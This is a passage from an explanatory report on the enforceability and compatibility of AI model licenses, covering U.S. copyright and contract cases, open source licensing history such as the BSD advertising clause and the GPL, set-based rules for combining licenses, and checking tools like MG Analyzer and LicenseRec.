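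In 2024 Meta lost a case against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court held that Meta's terms did not cover collection by someone who was not logged in. Hansen and colleagues explain that the result depended partly on wording, because an older version of Facebook's terms was written to bind everyone who used the site and the version in force was not. The Llama license is written to bind everyone who uses the model, so it avoids that problem. It would still have to satisfy courts that require reasonable notice, which someone who downloads an unlabeled copy has not had.

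A contract also needs *consideration*, which means that each side gives the other something. A free download can qualify, because the developer supplies the file and the recipient promises to respect the restrictions. Consideration is harder to find when the recipient gets the file from somebody else. The original developer then supplies only permission to use the weights, which the recipient doesn't need if the weights have no copyright.

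The larger obstacle is *privity*, the rule that a contract binds only its parties. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Courts have occasionally enforced terms against the next owner of a particular object or piece of software, but they dislike restrictions on things that the person imposing them does not own. An open-weight license also invites people to share the model, so the file quickly reaches people who have never dealt with the developer.

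Contract law lets an outsider enforce an agreement that the parties made for the outsider's benefit, which partly answers Mitchell's question about who could sue a harasser under OpenRAIL-M. If the company that improved the model had its users agree to the restrictions, and its terms named BigScience as a beneficiary, BigScience could probably sue a user directly. But OpenRAIL-M does not require anyone to name a beneficiary, and the rule gives BigScience no rights against a user who never agreed to the restrictions.

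### When copyright law overrides the contract

Even a clear agreement may be unenforceable if it gives a developer control that copyright law withholds. Contract law in the United States is state law, and section 301 of the federal Copyright Act *preempts*, or overrides, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. To decide whether a right is equivalent, courts ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim. The appeals courts disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as an extra element.

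In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a contract restricting use is generally enforceable even where copyright law does not prohibit that use. The court upheld a license that banned commercial use of a database of telephone listings, reasoning that a contract affects only those who make it, whereas copyright is a right against everybody. Hansen and colleagues cite decisions from the Fourth, Fifth and Eighth Circuits that take a similar view. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a ban on reverse engineering, although the defendant argued that fair use would have allowed the practice. One judge dissented, arguing that sellers could abolish fair use by putting such terms in every package.

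The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has ruled the other way. *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) concerned Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius owned no copyright in the lyrics, but its terms prohibited copying from the site. Another company had copied the transcriptions and licensed them to Google, which displayed them in search results. The court dismissed the contract claim because a promise not to copy protects the same thing as copyright. The Sixth Circuit also holds that copyright law preempts a promise that amounts only to not reproducing, performing, distributing or displaying a work.

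Commentators disagree about how to classify some of the other courts. McCabe contrasts the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988) with *ProCD*, but in 2017 the law professor Guy Rub, quoted by Henderson and Lemley, counted the Fifth Circuit among the courts that let contracts stand. *Vault* depended on a Louisiana statute that expressly allowed software licenses to prohibit copying, so it may have little bearing on an ordinary contract. Rub also included the Ninth Circuit, but Henderson and Lemley now think it may be moving towards the stricter view, which would matter a great deal to the AI companies based in California.

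A developer cannot easily avoid preemption by arguing that weights have no copyright. Courts have overridden state-law claims over facts and other unprotected material, because contracts could otherwise restrict what Congress chose to leave free. But the Eleventh Circuit allowed a claim over ideas in 2004, reasoning that ideas fall outside the subject matter of copyright altogether. A developer could make the same argument about weights if a court considered them a mere process. Henderson and Lemley think the decision was wrong and hope other courts will ignore it.

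Courts can also override a contract that obstructs the purposes of copyright law, even if section 301 does not cover it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling users' public posts, which X did not own. Judge William Alsup ruled that X was using terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to run a private copyright system. He added that copyright law would not override state privacy laws in the same way, because they serve a different purpose.

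That exception helps use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley expect terms against impersonation or malicious code to fare better than terms against competing models, because the first group protects privacy and public safety. A ban on surveillance belongs in that group. Surveillance has little to do with copying, which made such a ban weak under *MDY* but helps it against preemption, because a promise not to spy on people does not imitate copyright. The pass-through clause controls redistribution and derivatives, so it works well as a copyright condition, but a court might preempt it for the same reason if the weights have no copyright. A license may therefore need copyright to carry its restrictions down the chain of recipients and contract to enforce them at the end of it.

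Even the better clauses are not certain to bind. Henderson and Lemley think Alsup's reasoning could also apply to responsible-use terms, especially vague ones, if other courts adopt it.

Hansen and colleagues note that the United States lacks statutes that stop contracts from overriding users' rights under copyright law. The EU has some, such as those covering text and data mining by research organizations. These rules protect specific acts of copying and analysis, so in Germany or France they would not obviously invalidate a license's ban on surveillance.

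McCabe, a lawyer who negotiated technology contracts for twenty years, writes that these agreements can also give a company something close to ownership of what a model has learned, which copyright deliberately leaves unowned. McCabe calls this a "contractual derivative", using the term more narrowly than above. The essay is about contracts for AI services. In its main example, a bank pays for a fraud detection system, which improves as it trains on the bank's transactions and fraud labels. The contract gives all improvements to the vendor, which later sells the better system to the bank's competitors.

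McCabe proposes that courts ask whether a contract restricts learning that copyright law allows, whether the customer could see and value what it was giving up, and whether enforcement would undermine the limits of copyright. If the answers weigh against the contract, McCabe would not treat it as void but thinks a court should hesitate before enforcing it.

These questions distinguish quite well between the terms of a model license. Google's older Gemma terms treat distilled models as derivatives, which gives Google control over what others learn from the model. McCabe's argument applies fairly strongly to that definition, although it is at least visible in the license, unlike the bank's future losses. A ban on surveillance doesn't give Google that control, because competitors can still study the model, copy its methods and build on it, as long as they don't use it for surveillance.

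### When one developer drops the terms

Suppose A publishes a model under a license that forbids surveillance and allows redistribution only if the restrictions go with every copy. B clicks to accept the license, downloads the model, fine-tunes it and publishes the complete new weights labeled "MIT". C, who has never seen A's license, downloads them from B's page and uses them to track people at demonstrations. All three are in the United States.

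| | If the weights have copyright | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Infringement, for distributing the weights without the restrictions. Also breach of contract. | Breach of contract only. Some courts might preempt the claim. |
| A against C | Infringement, for copying the weights without permission. The surveillance probably adds nothing. | Almost certainly no claim. |

A has some claim against B in either case, because B clicked. Whether A has any claim against C depends almost entirely on copyright.

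If copyright protects the weights, B's position is much like Katzer's, because B distributed an adapted copy without the terms that had to accompany it.

The MIT label does not protect C either. B could not give C a permission over A's weights that B did not have, and a person who copies without permission infringes even if they honestly believed they had it. A's claim does not depend on the demonstrations, because someone who downloaded B's model to write poems would have infringed in the same way.

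C could answer that A's license is open to everyone, including people who have not read it, so A permitted the download. The dispute would then be about the surveillance clause, which is probably only a covenant under *MDY*. But C can hardly rely on the license while rejecting its terms, so this defense would strengthen A's contract claim.

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, A has to rely on B's promise. In the Seventh Circuit, that promise would probably survive preemption. In the Second Circuit, B would argue that a duty to attach terms to every copy and every derivative amounts to control over distribution, and *Genius* gives that argument considerable support. A would reply that B may copy and distribute as much as it likes and only has to pass on a rule against surveillance. Even if A won that argument, it would have trouble quantifying its loss. If B had taken the weights from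 an unlabeled copy without clicking to accept any terms, A would probably have no claim against B.

C has copied something that nobody owns and has promised nothing. A might accuse C of interfering with B's contract, but C did not know that the contract existed, and Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to defeat most such claims anyway. B has no claim either, since the MIT license allows any use, including surveillance. If B had kept A's restrictions and made C click to accept them, B could sue C for breach of contract, and so could A if B's terms made A a beneficiary.

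## What open source licensing learned about incompatible terms

License terms can cause trouble even if nobody goes to court. An operating system contains code from hundreds of authors, and whoever distributes it has to comply with all of their licenses at once. Licenses are *compatible* if this is possible. In the 1990s and 2000s, programmers learned how much trouble small differences between licenses can cause, and some of the problems took decades to fix.

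### The BSD advertising clause

The University of California, Berkeley, distributed its version of Unix, known as BSD, under a short permissive license. Until 1999, the license required all advertising that mentioned the software to include a sentence crediting the university and its contributors. *The BSD License Problem* explains that other developers copied the license for their own programs but replaced the university's name with their own. Advertising that mentioned several of these programs therefore had to include a different sentence for each name. Stallman, who wrote the paper and the GPL, counted 75 such sentences in a 1997 version of NetBSD, an operating system descended from Berkeley's, which would have required a full-page advertisement.

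The lawyer Lawrence Rosen, quoted in *Advertising Clauses in Licenses* (Self, 2002), however, was "unmoved" by the long list of acknowledgments, because he thought people who write free software deserve credit. The clause was also vague. Flameeyes (2007), in *A shadow lies upon all BSD distributions*, asks whether "advertising material" includes a poster, a booth at an expo or a magazine article. In 2007, a developer withdrew the installation files of Gentoo/FreeBSD from download servers, fearing legal trouble for the foundation behind the project. The safe options were to get permission from everyone involved or to list at least 110 acknowledgments.

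Stallman persuaded a Berkeley dean, Hal Varian, to take up the issue, and the university agreed to drop the clause after two years of discussions. *BSD Change 1999* (Hoskins, 1999), a letter from the university's licensing office, deleted it immediately, but only from Berkeley's own code. Everyone who had based a license on Berkeley's had to decide separately whether to do the same.

The NetBSD Foundation removed the advertising clause in 2008, changing the license text in 7,104 files. Crooks (2008), in *The NetBSD Foundation Moves to a Two Clause BSD License*, reports that worries about the clause had kept NetBSD code out of commercial products, while some organizations had ignored it. In May 2025, almost 26 years after Berkeley's letter, Spinellis, in *I'm removing the BSD advertising clause*, waived the clause for a text-editing tool written in the 1980s. Most versions of Linux still included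 a test file from that tool with the old license in it.

### The GPL's ban on further restrictions

The advertising clause was a nuisance when code was combined with work under other permissive licenses, but it conflicted with the GPL. Under the copyleft rule in version 2, reprinted in SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, anyone who distributes a derivative "may not impose any further restrictions" on recipients' rights. The old BSD license requires a programmer who distributes its code combined with GPL code to pass on the advertising duty, which the GPL forbids. Under Section 7 of the GPL, someone who cannot meet both sets of terms may not distribute the program at all, though they can still run it privately.

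The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, also treats two terms in Apache 2.0 as further restrictions, because version 2 of the GPL has no equivalent terms. One, which the GPL's author, Richard Stallman, approves of, ends the patent license of anyone who brings a patent suit over the software. The other, in section 9, makes redistributors who offer their own warranty cover any liability this creates for the original developers. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License v2.0 and GPL Compatibility* describes unsuccessful efforts to change the FSF's mind and advises developers to respect the FSF's interpretation anyway.

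The Free Software Foundation (FSF) had promised that version 3 of the GPL, published in 2007, would be compatible with the Apache License 2.0. In April of that year, eWeek's *Are GPLv3 and Apache 2 Incompatible?* (2007) reported that the FSF had given up. The remaining obstacle was the phrase "by reason of" in section 9 of the Apache license, which might have covered quite remote liabilities. The FSF and the Apache Software Foundation then talked. According to the FSF's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007), Apache had only ever meant "directly as a result of", which the FSF could accept. The FSF rewrote section 7 of the new GPL so that people could add a clause of this kind to their own contributions.

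Section 7 of GPLv3 lists the extra terms that the license allows. They cover matters such as warranties, credit, trademarks and indemnities, and none of them concerns what people do with the software. Any other added restriction counts as a "further restriction", which recipients may remove. Behavioral use clauses are not on the list, so developers generally cannot combine material under a RAIL with GPL code in one work.

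A GPL version 3 project can include Apache 2.0 code, and the combined program is then under the GPL. But an Apache project cannot include GPL code, because the Apache Software Foundation releases all its software under Apache 2.0.

Stallman points out in *License Compatibility and Relicensing* that two copyleft licenses conflict by design. If each requires the combined program to be under that license only, nobody can comply with both. Even versions 2 and 3 of the GPL are incompatible for this reason. To avoid this, the FSF asks authors to release code under a given version "or any later version", but the Linux kernel's developers never adopted that wording and still use version 2.

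Other licenses explicitly allow their code to be distributed under the GPL. CeCILL, a French copyleft license, lets people move code to the GPL but not back. The Mozilla Public License (MPL) requires changes to MPL files to stay under the MPL, which used to keep those files out of GPL programs. Version 2.0, from 2012, lets a developer who combines MPL files with a GPL program distribute the files under the GPL as well. An author can rule this out by attaching a notice.

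Two programs can be legally incompatible even when they have the same license. The license of TeX, a typesetting program, allows people to distribute a modified version only as the original plus a file of differences. Stallman notes that if two programs both have this license, nobody may distribute a merger of them, because neither can be the "original" for the other.

Sometimes nobody resolves the conflict, and distributors have to decide how much risk to take. Sun Microsystems released ZFS, a file system, under the CDDL, a license that conflicts with the Linux kernel's GPL. Fontana's *7 notable legal developments in open source in 2016* reports that two Linux distributors responded differently. Debian decided to offer ZFS only as source code, in an archive separate from its official system. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, announced that it would ship a compiled module.

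Two legal organizations in the free software world agreed that Debian's approach was lawful but disagreed about Canonical's. The Software Freedom Conservancy considered Canonical's approach copyright infringement. The Software Freedom Law Center thought that Canonical was breaking the letter of the GPL but not its spirit, which was acceptable as long as the kernel's copyright holders didn't object. It also considered Canonical's potential liability negligible. A large company with legal advice could therefore choose to accept the risk of combining code under incompatible licenses.

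### The attempt to reduce the number of licenses

By 2004, people were asking the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to clear out what its *License Proliferation Project* calls "licensing deadwood". The OSI set up a committee, which found that individuals and small companies mostly had trouble choosing a license. Larger companies worried that some licenses could not be combined and that reading all the licenses in one product took too long.

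The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s License Proliferation Committee first tried to sort licenses into recommended and non-recommended ones, but decided that this was a policy question for the OSI's board. Its *Report of License Proliferation Committee and draft FAQ* (2006) instead sorts 58 licenses into more neutral groups.

| Group | Licenses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, or used by a strong community | 9 | MIT |
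| Special purpose | 3 | NASA's license |
| Redundant with a more popular license | 9 | Fair License |
| Specific to one author, so others cannot reuse them | 24 | Nokia Open Source License |
| Miscellaneous | 5 | Artistic License |
| Superseded by a newer version | 4 | Apache 1.1 |
| Retired by its author | 4 | Intel Open Source License |

The committee had a good argument for favoring popular licenses, since people already broadly agree on what they mean, and this may even influence a judge. But the popular group included GPL version 2 and three licenses that the FSF considers incompatible with it: Apache 2.0, the CDDL and MPL 1.1. If everyone had followed the committee's advice, choosing a license would have been easier, but the larger companies would still have had licenses that did not combine.

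The OSI could not force anyone to give up a license. It had already begun to ask that new licenses be clear, reusable and different from existing ones, and volunteers were building an online tool to help people find a suitable license. Six years later, committee member Smith (2012) wrote in *license committee* that few licenses seemed to have been retired. New ones appeared to be arriving more slowly, but Smith did not know whether the report was the reason. The OSI has since decided to replace the groups with descriptive tags, according to the Open Source Initiative's *How the OSI checks if new licenses comply with the Open Source Definition*. A working group also proposed a "Preferred" category, close to the recommendation the first committee had dropped.

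The OSI's tool was meant to steer people towards an existing license, whereas RAIL's license generator assembles a new one from fifteen optional clauses. If people can choose each clause independently, there are 32,768 possible combinations. The generator makes it easy to produce licenses that differ slightly, and such differences were the origin of NetBSD's 75 sentences.

### Earlier software licenses that restricted use

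Another Berkeley license is an early precedent for the pass-through clause. Perens (1999), in *The Open Source Definition*, describes an electronic design program whose license barred the South African police from using it. Perens calls this a laudable sentiment during apartheid. Apartheid had ended by the time of the essay, but the restriction still applied to people who had acquired the program under that license and to the versions they had derived from it.

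Perens, who drafted the Open Source Definition, gives this story as the reason for clause 5, which prohibits discrimination against persons or groups. He explains clause 6, which prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavor, by saying that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group must be equally free to use a program, and that their arguments belong in Congress. He also says a license doesn't need to forbid crime, because criminal law applies to users anyway.

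The official reasons are more practical. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) justifies clause 5 by the need for the widest range of contributors. A license may remind users of export controls but may not include them as terms. Clause 6 is mainly meant to stop "license traps" that keep businesses out. This is a weak argument against a ban on surveillance, because such a ban excludes few businesses. Perens' argument is stronger because it applies to any restriction that depends on a political judgment.

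#### "Good, not Evil"

The best-known use restriction in software may have been a joke. Douglas Crockford released several tools for JSON, a common data format, and for JavaScript under the MIT license with one added sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The tools were useful, so many other programs included them, and the people responsible for those programs had to decide whether the added sentence mattered.

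In 2012, a Debian developer jokingly proposed declaring that use in Debian is by definition not evil. Debian's *Re* (2012) replied that the license had come up many times on the project's legal list and that participants had always judged it non-free. Google had also rejected it from its code-hosting site. Debian's package checker now reports the license as an error, as Debian's *license-problem-json-evil* shows. Fedora, another Linux distribution, does not allow it either, as Izdebski (2019) confirmed on a Fedora list. When a Fedora reviewer found the restriction in a web server package, Red Hat Bugzilla's *Review Request* gave the options of removing the code or getting it relicensed.

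For years, the Apache Software Foundation put the JSON license, which requires that software be used "for Good, not Evil", in the same category as its own license. In October 2016, Ted Dunning asked the foundation to reconsider because the JSON license was discouraging people from adopting Apache software. According to Black Duck, a company that audits software licenses, the foundation had called the clause "clearly a joke" but came to worry that other companies' lawyers might not read it that way. The foundation banned new uses and gave existing projects several months to find a replacement. Dunning updated an independently written library for those projects to use instead.

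Crockford refused many requests to change the license but made some exceptions. He gave permission for IBM and "its customers, partners, and minions, to use JSLint for evil", JSLint being one of the tools under the license. Bourg (2014) reports in *libjson-java contains non free elements from json.org* that Crockford also released a copy of the JSON library under Apache 2.0 in 2006, for a single Apache project. A usable version therefore existed ten years before the ban, but most people who depended on the library had the restricted one.

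Some developers thought the clause was unenforceable and so harmless. The FSF replied that nobody can safely presume this. In a reader discussion of *Apache and the JSON license* on the news site LWN, elw (2016) objected that employees of the National Security Agency would call their surveillance good, while many others would call it evil. Another reader answered that good and evil still mean something, even if people disagree about the details. A third said the clause harmed only "the good guys", because evildoers ignore licenses. These accounts give no sign that the clause prevented any evil, but plenty of evidence that careful people spent time dealing with it.

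#### The Hippocratic License

The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke tried to be more precise with the Hippocratic License, first published in 2019, which forbade uses that harm people in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This gives a court a more specific standard than "Evil", although the Declaration mostly addresses what states owe people, so applying it to a company takes some interpretation. The OSI still said that the license did not comply with the Open Source Definition. Version 3.0, from 2021, lets each developer add optional modules on subjects such as mass surveillance or military activities, so two Hippocratic Licenses can contain different restrictions, as two RAILs can.

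### Which lessons apply to models

Supporters of behavioral use clauses answer that a model can do harm more directly than a JSON library can. A model can write a thousand threatening messages on the day someone downloads it, whereas someone would have to build a great deal around a library that only reads and writes data before it could hurt anyone. The developer may also know where the model is unreliable, so a ban on using the model to interpret medical results is partly a safety warning. Perens could rely on criminal law, but Contractor and colleagues were worried about harms that legislators had not yet dealt with.

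The risks do differ, but only in degree. Software for breaking into computers is also dangerous from the first day, and the Open Source Definition makes no exception for it. The argument about legislation is stronger, though it weakens as countries pass laws on AI. Even if both arguments are right, the restrictions are no easier to combine.

The history of the advertising clause applies most directly to AI model licenses. Meta's required labels, "Built with Llama" and "Built with Muse", closely resemble the sentence Berkeley required. Lists of forbidden uses have also spread by copying and editing, as when BigCode reworded BigScience's clauses. Each list may be easy to follow alone, but a company that ships several models has to read all of them and pass on the right one with each model.

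Removing a restriction may be even harder for models than for software. Google could copy Berkeley and drop its terms for the older Gemma models in a one-page letter. But the pass-through clause should have put the restrictions into every redistributor's own agreements, and each redistributor would have to remove them separately, as each imitator of the BSD license did. Redistributors might want to do so because, as the South African example shows, a license keeps its restrictions after the reason for them has gone.

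Experience with software licenses also suggests that compatibility has to be written into a license, and that it helps to name the other licenses. GPL version 3 and MPL 2.0 both did this after years of compatibility problems. BigCode's license partly does this by letting people replace its restrictions with "similar" ones, but they have to judge for themselves whether another license's list is similar enough.

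Other parts of open source's experience apply poorly to AI models. Debian, Fedora and Apache decide which software to include, and their refusals pressure developers to fix their licenses. Hugging Face lets anyone upload a model under almost any license label, so a license that Debian would have rejected can spread there for years. Companies' lawyers still apply some pressure, but only one company at a time.

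Copyleft also has a clear object, source code, which GPL version 2 defines as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. Someone who receives a program can check whether the source came with it and compiles. A behavioral use clause covers what people do later, often on their own computers, and nobody can check compliance by inspecting the weights. The GPL avoids this problem by not restricting how people run a program.

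Software is also easier to take apart than a merged model. When programmers combine code under permissive licenses, each file usually keeps its own notice. If the code is merged so thoroughly that nobody can tell the parts apart, Stallman advises attaching all the licenses to the result. Such thorough mixing is unusual in software but normal in merged models, because averaging two sets of weights leaves no part that belongs to only one of them.

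Open source licensing offers even less guidance on distillation. GPL version 2 covers a program's output only if the output contains enough of the program to count as a work based on it, so it doesn't cover text that someone writes in a GPL-licensed editor. Google's terms for Gemma, by contrast, may apply to a model that someone trains on Gemma's outputs.

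## Rules for combining several licenses

Open source developers settled most license compatibility questions one pair at a time, while computer scientists have looked for general rules that would work for any pair. They treat a license as a list of actions, such as modifying, distributing or selling a work, and record whether the license permits, requires or forbids each one.

### The basic rules

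Moreau, Serrano-Alvarado and colleagues (2019), in *A License-Based Search Engine*, give each action one of four statuses, ranked from least to most restrictive: undefined, permitted, required and prohibited. One license is at least as restrictive as another if its status for every action is at least as restrictive. Material under license A can usually go into a work under license B if B is at least as restrictive as A. For example, CC BY material can go into a CC BY-NC work, but not the other way round, because both Creative Commons licenses require credit but only CC BY-NC forbids commercial use.

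Often neither license is stricter overall. If one forbids medical advice and the other forbids military use, a product that combines material under both needs new terms. Kieffer, Serrano-Alvarado and Bernelin (2025), in *Composing complex licenses to facilitate contextual resources reuse*, describe how to find the least restrictive terms that comply with both. Write each license as three sets: the actions it permits (P), its duties (D) and the actions it forbids (F). A product with parents 1 and 2 then has these terms:

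- Duties: D = D₁ ∪ D₂, everything that either parent requires.
- Prohibitions: F = F₁ ∪ F₂, everything that either parent forbids.
- Permissions: P = (P₁ ∩ P₂) − F, everything that both parents permit and neither forbids.
- The combination fails if D and F overlap, because one parent then requires what the other forbids.

Combining CC BY and CC BY-NC gives CC BY-NC. Licenses fail to combine only when their terms contradict each other, for example if one required a company to store users' requests to look for misuse and another forbade storing them. No license for the product could satisfy both. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI models and the software that uses them, adopts the same definition of a conflict, a duty in one license that another prohibits.

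### Why use restrictions stack

A developer can obey any number of bans at once by doing none of the forbidden things, so licenses can conflict only if at least one of them requires the developer to do something. A pass-through clause imposes such a duty, but two of these clauses rarely conflict. If one license requires a redistributor to impose a ban on surveillance and another requires a ban on disinformation, the redistributor can impose both, because a RAIL sets minimum terms and does not forbid extra restrictions. The restrictions *stack*, so the product carries all of them.

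The conflict between two copyleft licenses also follows from the model. A copyleft license requires the use of its own terms and prohibits adding others, so each license forbids what the other requires. The exception is a license that explicitly accepts another, as version 3 of the GPL does with the AGPL, a related license for software that people use over a network.

If both licenses just listed "share alike" among their duties, the union would contain that duty once and show no conflict. Moreau and colleagues therefore add a separate constraint for licenses that require derivatives to stay under the same license only. Kieffer and colleagues exclude such licenses from their method.

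The cost of stacking follows from the rule for permissions. Each new parent can leave the set of permitted uses as it was or make it smaller, but can never enlarge it. Suppose a product passes every request through three models, each under a different license:

| Use | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 license | CC BY-NC | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A school offers free homework help | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
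| A licensed clinic explains blood tests for free | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| An army plans an exercise | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| A company sells a travel app | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Each license permits three of the four uses, but the product can serve only the school.

A product that combines models must also follow the broadest version of each restriction. If it contains models under both BigScience's and BigCode's licenses, it must follow BigScience's broader bans on harassment and medical advice, which already cover BigCode's narrower versions. Kieffer and colleagues' algorithm would therefore delete BigCode's two clauses as unnecessary.

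Supporters of use restrictions could reply that the clauses are meant to survive every combination. That is a good answer for a ban on surveillance, since few people will miss the lost uses. It is a weaker answer for the clinic, because the rules also preserve badly drafted clauses, and nobody downstream has the power to correct them.

### Common pairings

The table applies these rules to a developer who wants to distribute a combined product.

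| Combination | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL and RAIL | Usually | The developer can follow both lists and pass both on. |
| Apache 2.0 material in a product under a RAIL | Yes | Apache 2.0 allows extra terms on a modified version if the notices stay. |
| RAIL material in a product under Apache 2.0 alone | No | The product's license would drop the use restrictions. |
| RAIL and GPL in one work | No | The RAIL requires restrictions that the GPL forbids. |
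| RAIL and GPL as separate works in one package | Usually | Each work keeps its own license. |
| RAIL and a non-commercial license | Usually | The bans stack, unless the non-commercial license also demands the same license for derivatives. |
| Llama license and another required label | Yes | The product can display both labels. |
| Llama license and another required first word in the model's name | No | A name has only one first word. |

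Combining models under two different RAILs can add documentation duties. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares a modified version of BigCode's model must supply a model card at least as good as the original. A developer who combines that model with one under another RAIL has this duty even if the second license doesn't mention documentation.

The Apache rows concern the license for the whole product. A developer can put their own code under Apache 2.0 and leave the weights under a RAIL, as long as recipients can tell which terms cover which part.

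A RAIL conflicts with the GPL because the GPL bans further restrictions, but that ban covers only the GPL work. Version 3 of the GPL lets people distribute a GPL program alongside separate and independent works, and calls the package an "aggregate". A photo editor under the GPL could therefore come with an image model under a RAIL. The developer has a good argument that the two are separate if the editor runs without the model and can load others in its place. The argument is weaker if the weights are built into the program and it does nothing without them.

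This argument does not work for merged weights. CKIP-Transformers, a family of Chinese language models, is licensed under GPL version 3. If someone averaged its weights with those of a similar model under a RAIL, both licenses would cover the whole result, and nobody could distribute it while complying with both. A developer could still use the merged model privately, subject to the RAIL's use restrictions.

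Non-commercial licenses are more complicated than the sets suggest. OpenRAIL-M lets people choose new terms for a derivative, including non-commercial ones, but Creative Commons licenses also limit the terms that people may add to the licensed material. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists this "CC Freedom Conflict" among the errors that its license checker can report. A cautious developer would ask the owner of the non-commercial model for permission.

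Two duties can conflict even if neither license openly forbids anything. A product can display both "Built with Llama" and "Built with Muse", but Meta also requires the names of some models to begin with "Llama". If another developer required names to begin with its own brand, no name could satisfy both rules. To detect this conflict, the model of the license terms would have to record each naming rule as a ban on names that begin any other way.

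### What the sets leave out

In the three sets, every permission is unconditional, but real licenses attach conditions about who the user is, where they are and when they act. For example, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on disclosure, notes that a license might allow only users in the United States, or exclude competitors or the weapons industry.

Kieffer and colleagues can handle many conditions of this kind by attaching a range of values to each rule. In their example, one license permits distribution on television and streaming services after 2030. The other permits it until 2050 but forbids television until 2040. The combined license allows streaming from 2030 to 2050 and television from 2040 to 2050. Territories work the same way. If one model's license excludes the European Union and another's covers only the European Union, nobody anywhere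 may use a product that needs both models.

Thresholds are harder because a user's circumstances change. Meta's Llama 4 license requires a separate agreement with any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. That date is fixed, so a company only needs to check once. The revenue threshold for Meta's Muse model, $20 million a month, could start to apply to a start-up years later, when it grows or a larger company buys it, and a calculation made when the models are merged would not show this.

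Use policies can also change after a model is released. Google may update its list of forbidden uses for the older Gemma models, so a combination that was allowed in May could break the rules in June even if nobody changed the weights. An update could also add a duty that conflicts with another parent model's license, and the developer would have no way to remove that parent from a merged model.

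Vague wording causes trouble earlier, when somebody decides what to put in the sets and must judge whether "harass" in one license is the same action as "bullying" in another. Researchers often avoid this by grouping whole licenses. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 765 different license strings on datasets, models and applications and sorted 270 of them into seven categories. The other 495 matched nothing in the paper's reference guides. OpenRAIL and Llama's license share a category, so replacing one with the other would appear to change nothing.

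Governing law adds to the vagueness. If one license requires disputes to be heard by a court in California and another by a court in China, the two courts could interpret the same word differently for the same merged model. The clauses themselves do not conflict, since each covers only its own agreement.

Finally, a developer can lose a license after receiving it. Gorwa and Veale, in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), note that Meta withdraws the Llama 2 license from anyone who uses the model to improve a different one, or who brings a copyright claim against Meta over Llama 2. If a developer loses the license for one parent of a merged model, the permissions from the other parents are of little use. Downstream users may also lose their rights if those rights depended on the developer's.

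Lawyers also worry about license combinations that are possible but impractical. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that a lawyer might reject a product with many separate notice duties even if none conflict. The 75 acknowledgments for NetBSD, for example, are impractical but would easily pass the test for contradictions.

### Turning the rules into software

ModelGo, a research tool for checking AI projects, applies rules like these to the steps used to make a model. Duan, Li and He presented the first version in *ModelGo* (2024), partly because some licenses can be revoked or do not clearly allow sublicensing, which puts derivatives at risk. MG Analyzer is the newer version, by Duan, Zhao and colleagues.

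A developer describes the project in a short Python program, listing the models, datasets and code, their licenses, and what was done with each, such as training or combining. The tool works out which components each result contains, then looks for matching license rules, each of which specifies a kind of input, an action and a kind of output. For example, one rule for GPL version 3 applies when someone combines code into a larger body of code. The result is then a derivative, so it needs a compatible license and must come with its source, among other conditions. The tool also checks whether each license grants the rights the developer needs.

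The resulting report's division into notices, warnings and errors fits the set model fairly well. A behavioral use clause produces only a warning that users must obey it, because bans accumulate. Restrictions that violate the GPL produce an error, as does commercial use of a non-commercial model. A revocable license or a forced-update clause produces a warning.

Duan and colleagues tested the tool on PhoBERT, a Vietnamese language model under the AGPL, combined with CKIP-Transformers. When they described a company selling access to the combination, the tool chose the AGPL for the result and warned that the company had to disclose the source. When they described the company selling only text the models generated, the tool no longer gave the disclosure warnings.

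These results depend on how the researchers translated software terms into model terms. The GPL's rules concern source code, and MG Analyzer has an option to treat weights and text collections as source code. Duan and colleagues turned this option on to find as many risks as possible, and say that the tool reports fewer problems with it off. They also use one action, "Combine", for both linking programs and aggregating them, although the GPL treats these very differently. The tool also needs an accurate description of how a model was made, and developers' descriptions are often incomplete.

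LicenseRec, the prototype that Jewitt and colleagues built for their 2025 study, needs less information. It looks up pairs of licenses in a table. The researchers started with one from the Open Source Automation Development Lab (OSADL), which assumes that two licenses are compatible if neither contains a copyleft clause. They added Creative Commons' published rules and their own reading of AI model licenses. If a product's license is incompatible with its components' licenses, LicenseRec finds the licenses that would be acceptable for all the components and suggests the most widely used.

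The researchers then compared three tables on links between models on Hugging Face and software on GitHub that uses them:

| Compatibility table | Model-to-software links in violation |
|---|---|
| LicenseRec | 35.5% |
| European Commission's licensing tool | 3.2% |
| Table from PeaTMOSS, an earlier study of model reuse | 1.1% |

Interoperable Europe, which hosts the Commission's tool, uses the same three-part model, describing each license by what users can, must and cannot do. Even so, the tool's result is about a tenth of LicenseRec's. Jewitt and colleagues explain that the older tables lack rules for AI licenses.

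Most of the 128,568 violations LicenseRec found depend on that addition, since 109,214 of them involved a model under an AI license used in software under a permissive one. Without the violations that start from an AI license, the rate would be about 4.9%, much closer to the Commission's figure.

Most of the 35.5% are also not conflicts by the paper's definition. MIT does not prohibit anyone from passing on use restrictions, so neither license prohibits what the other requires. The only problem is that the software's license label omits the restrictions. This helps explain why LicenseRec could suggest a suitable license for 86.4% of the violations.

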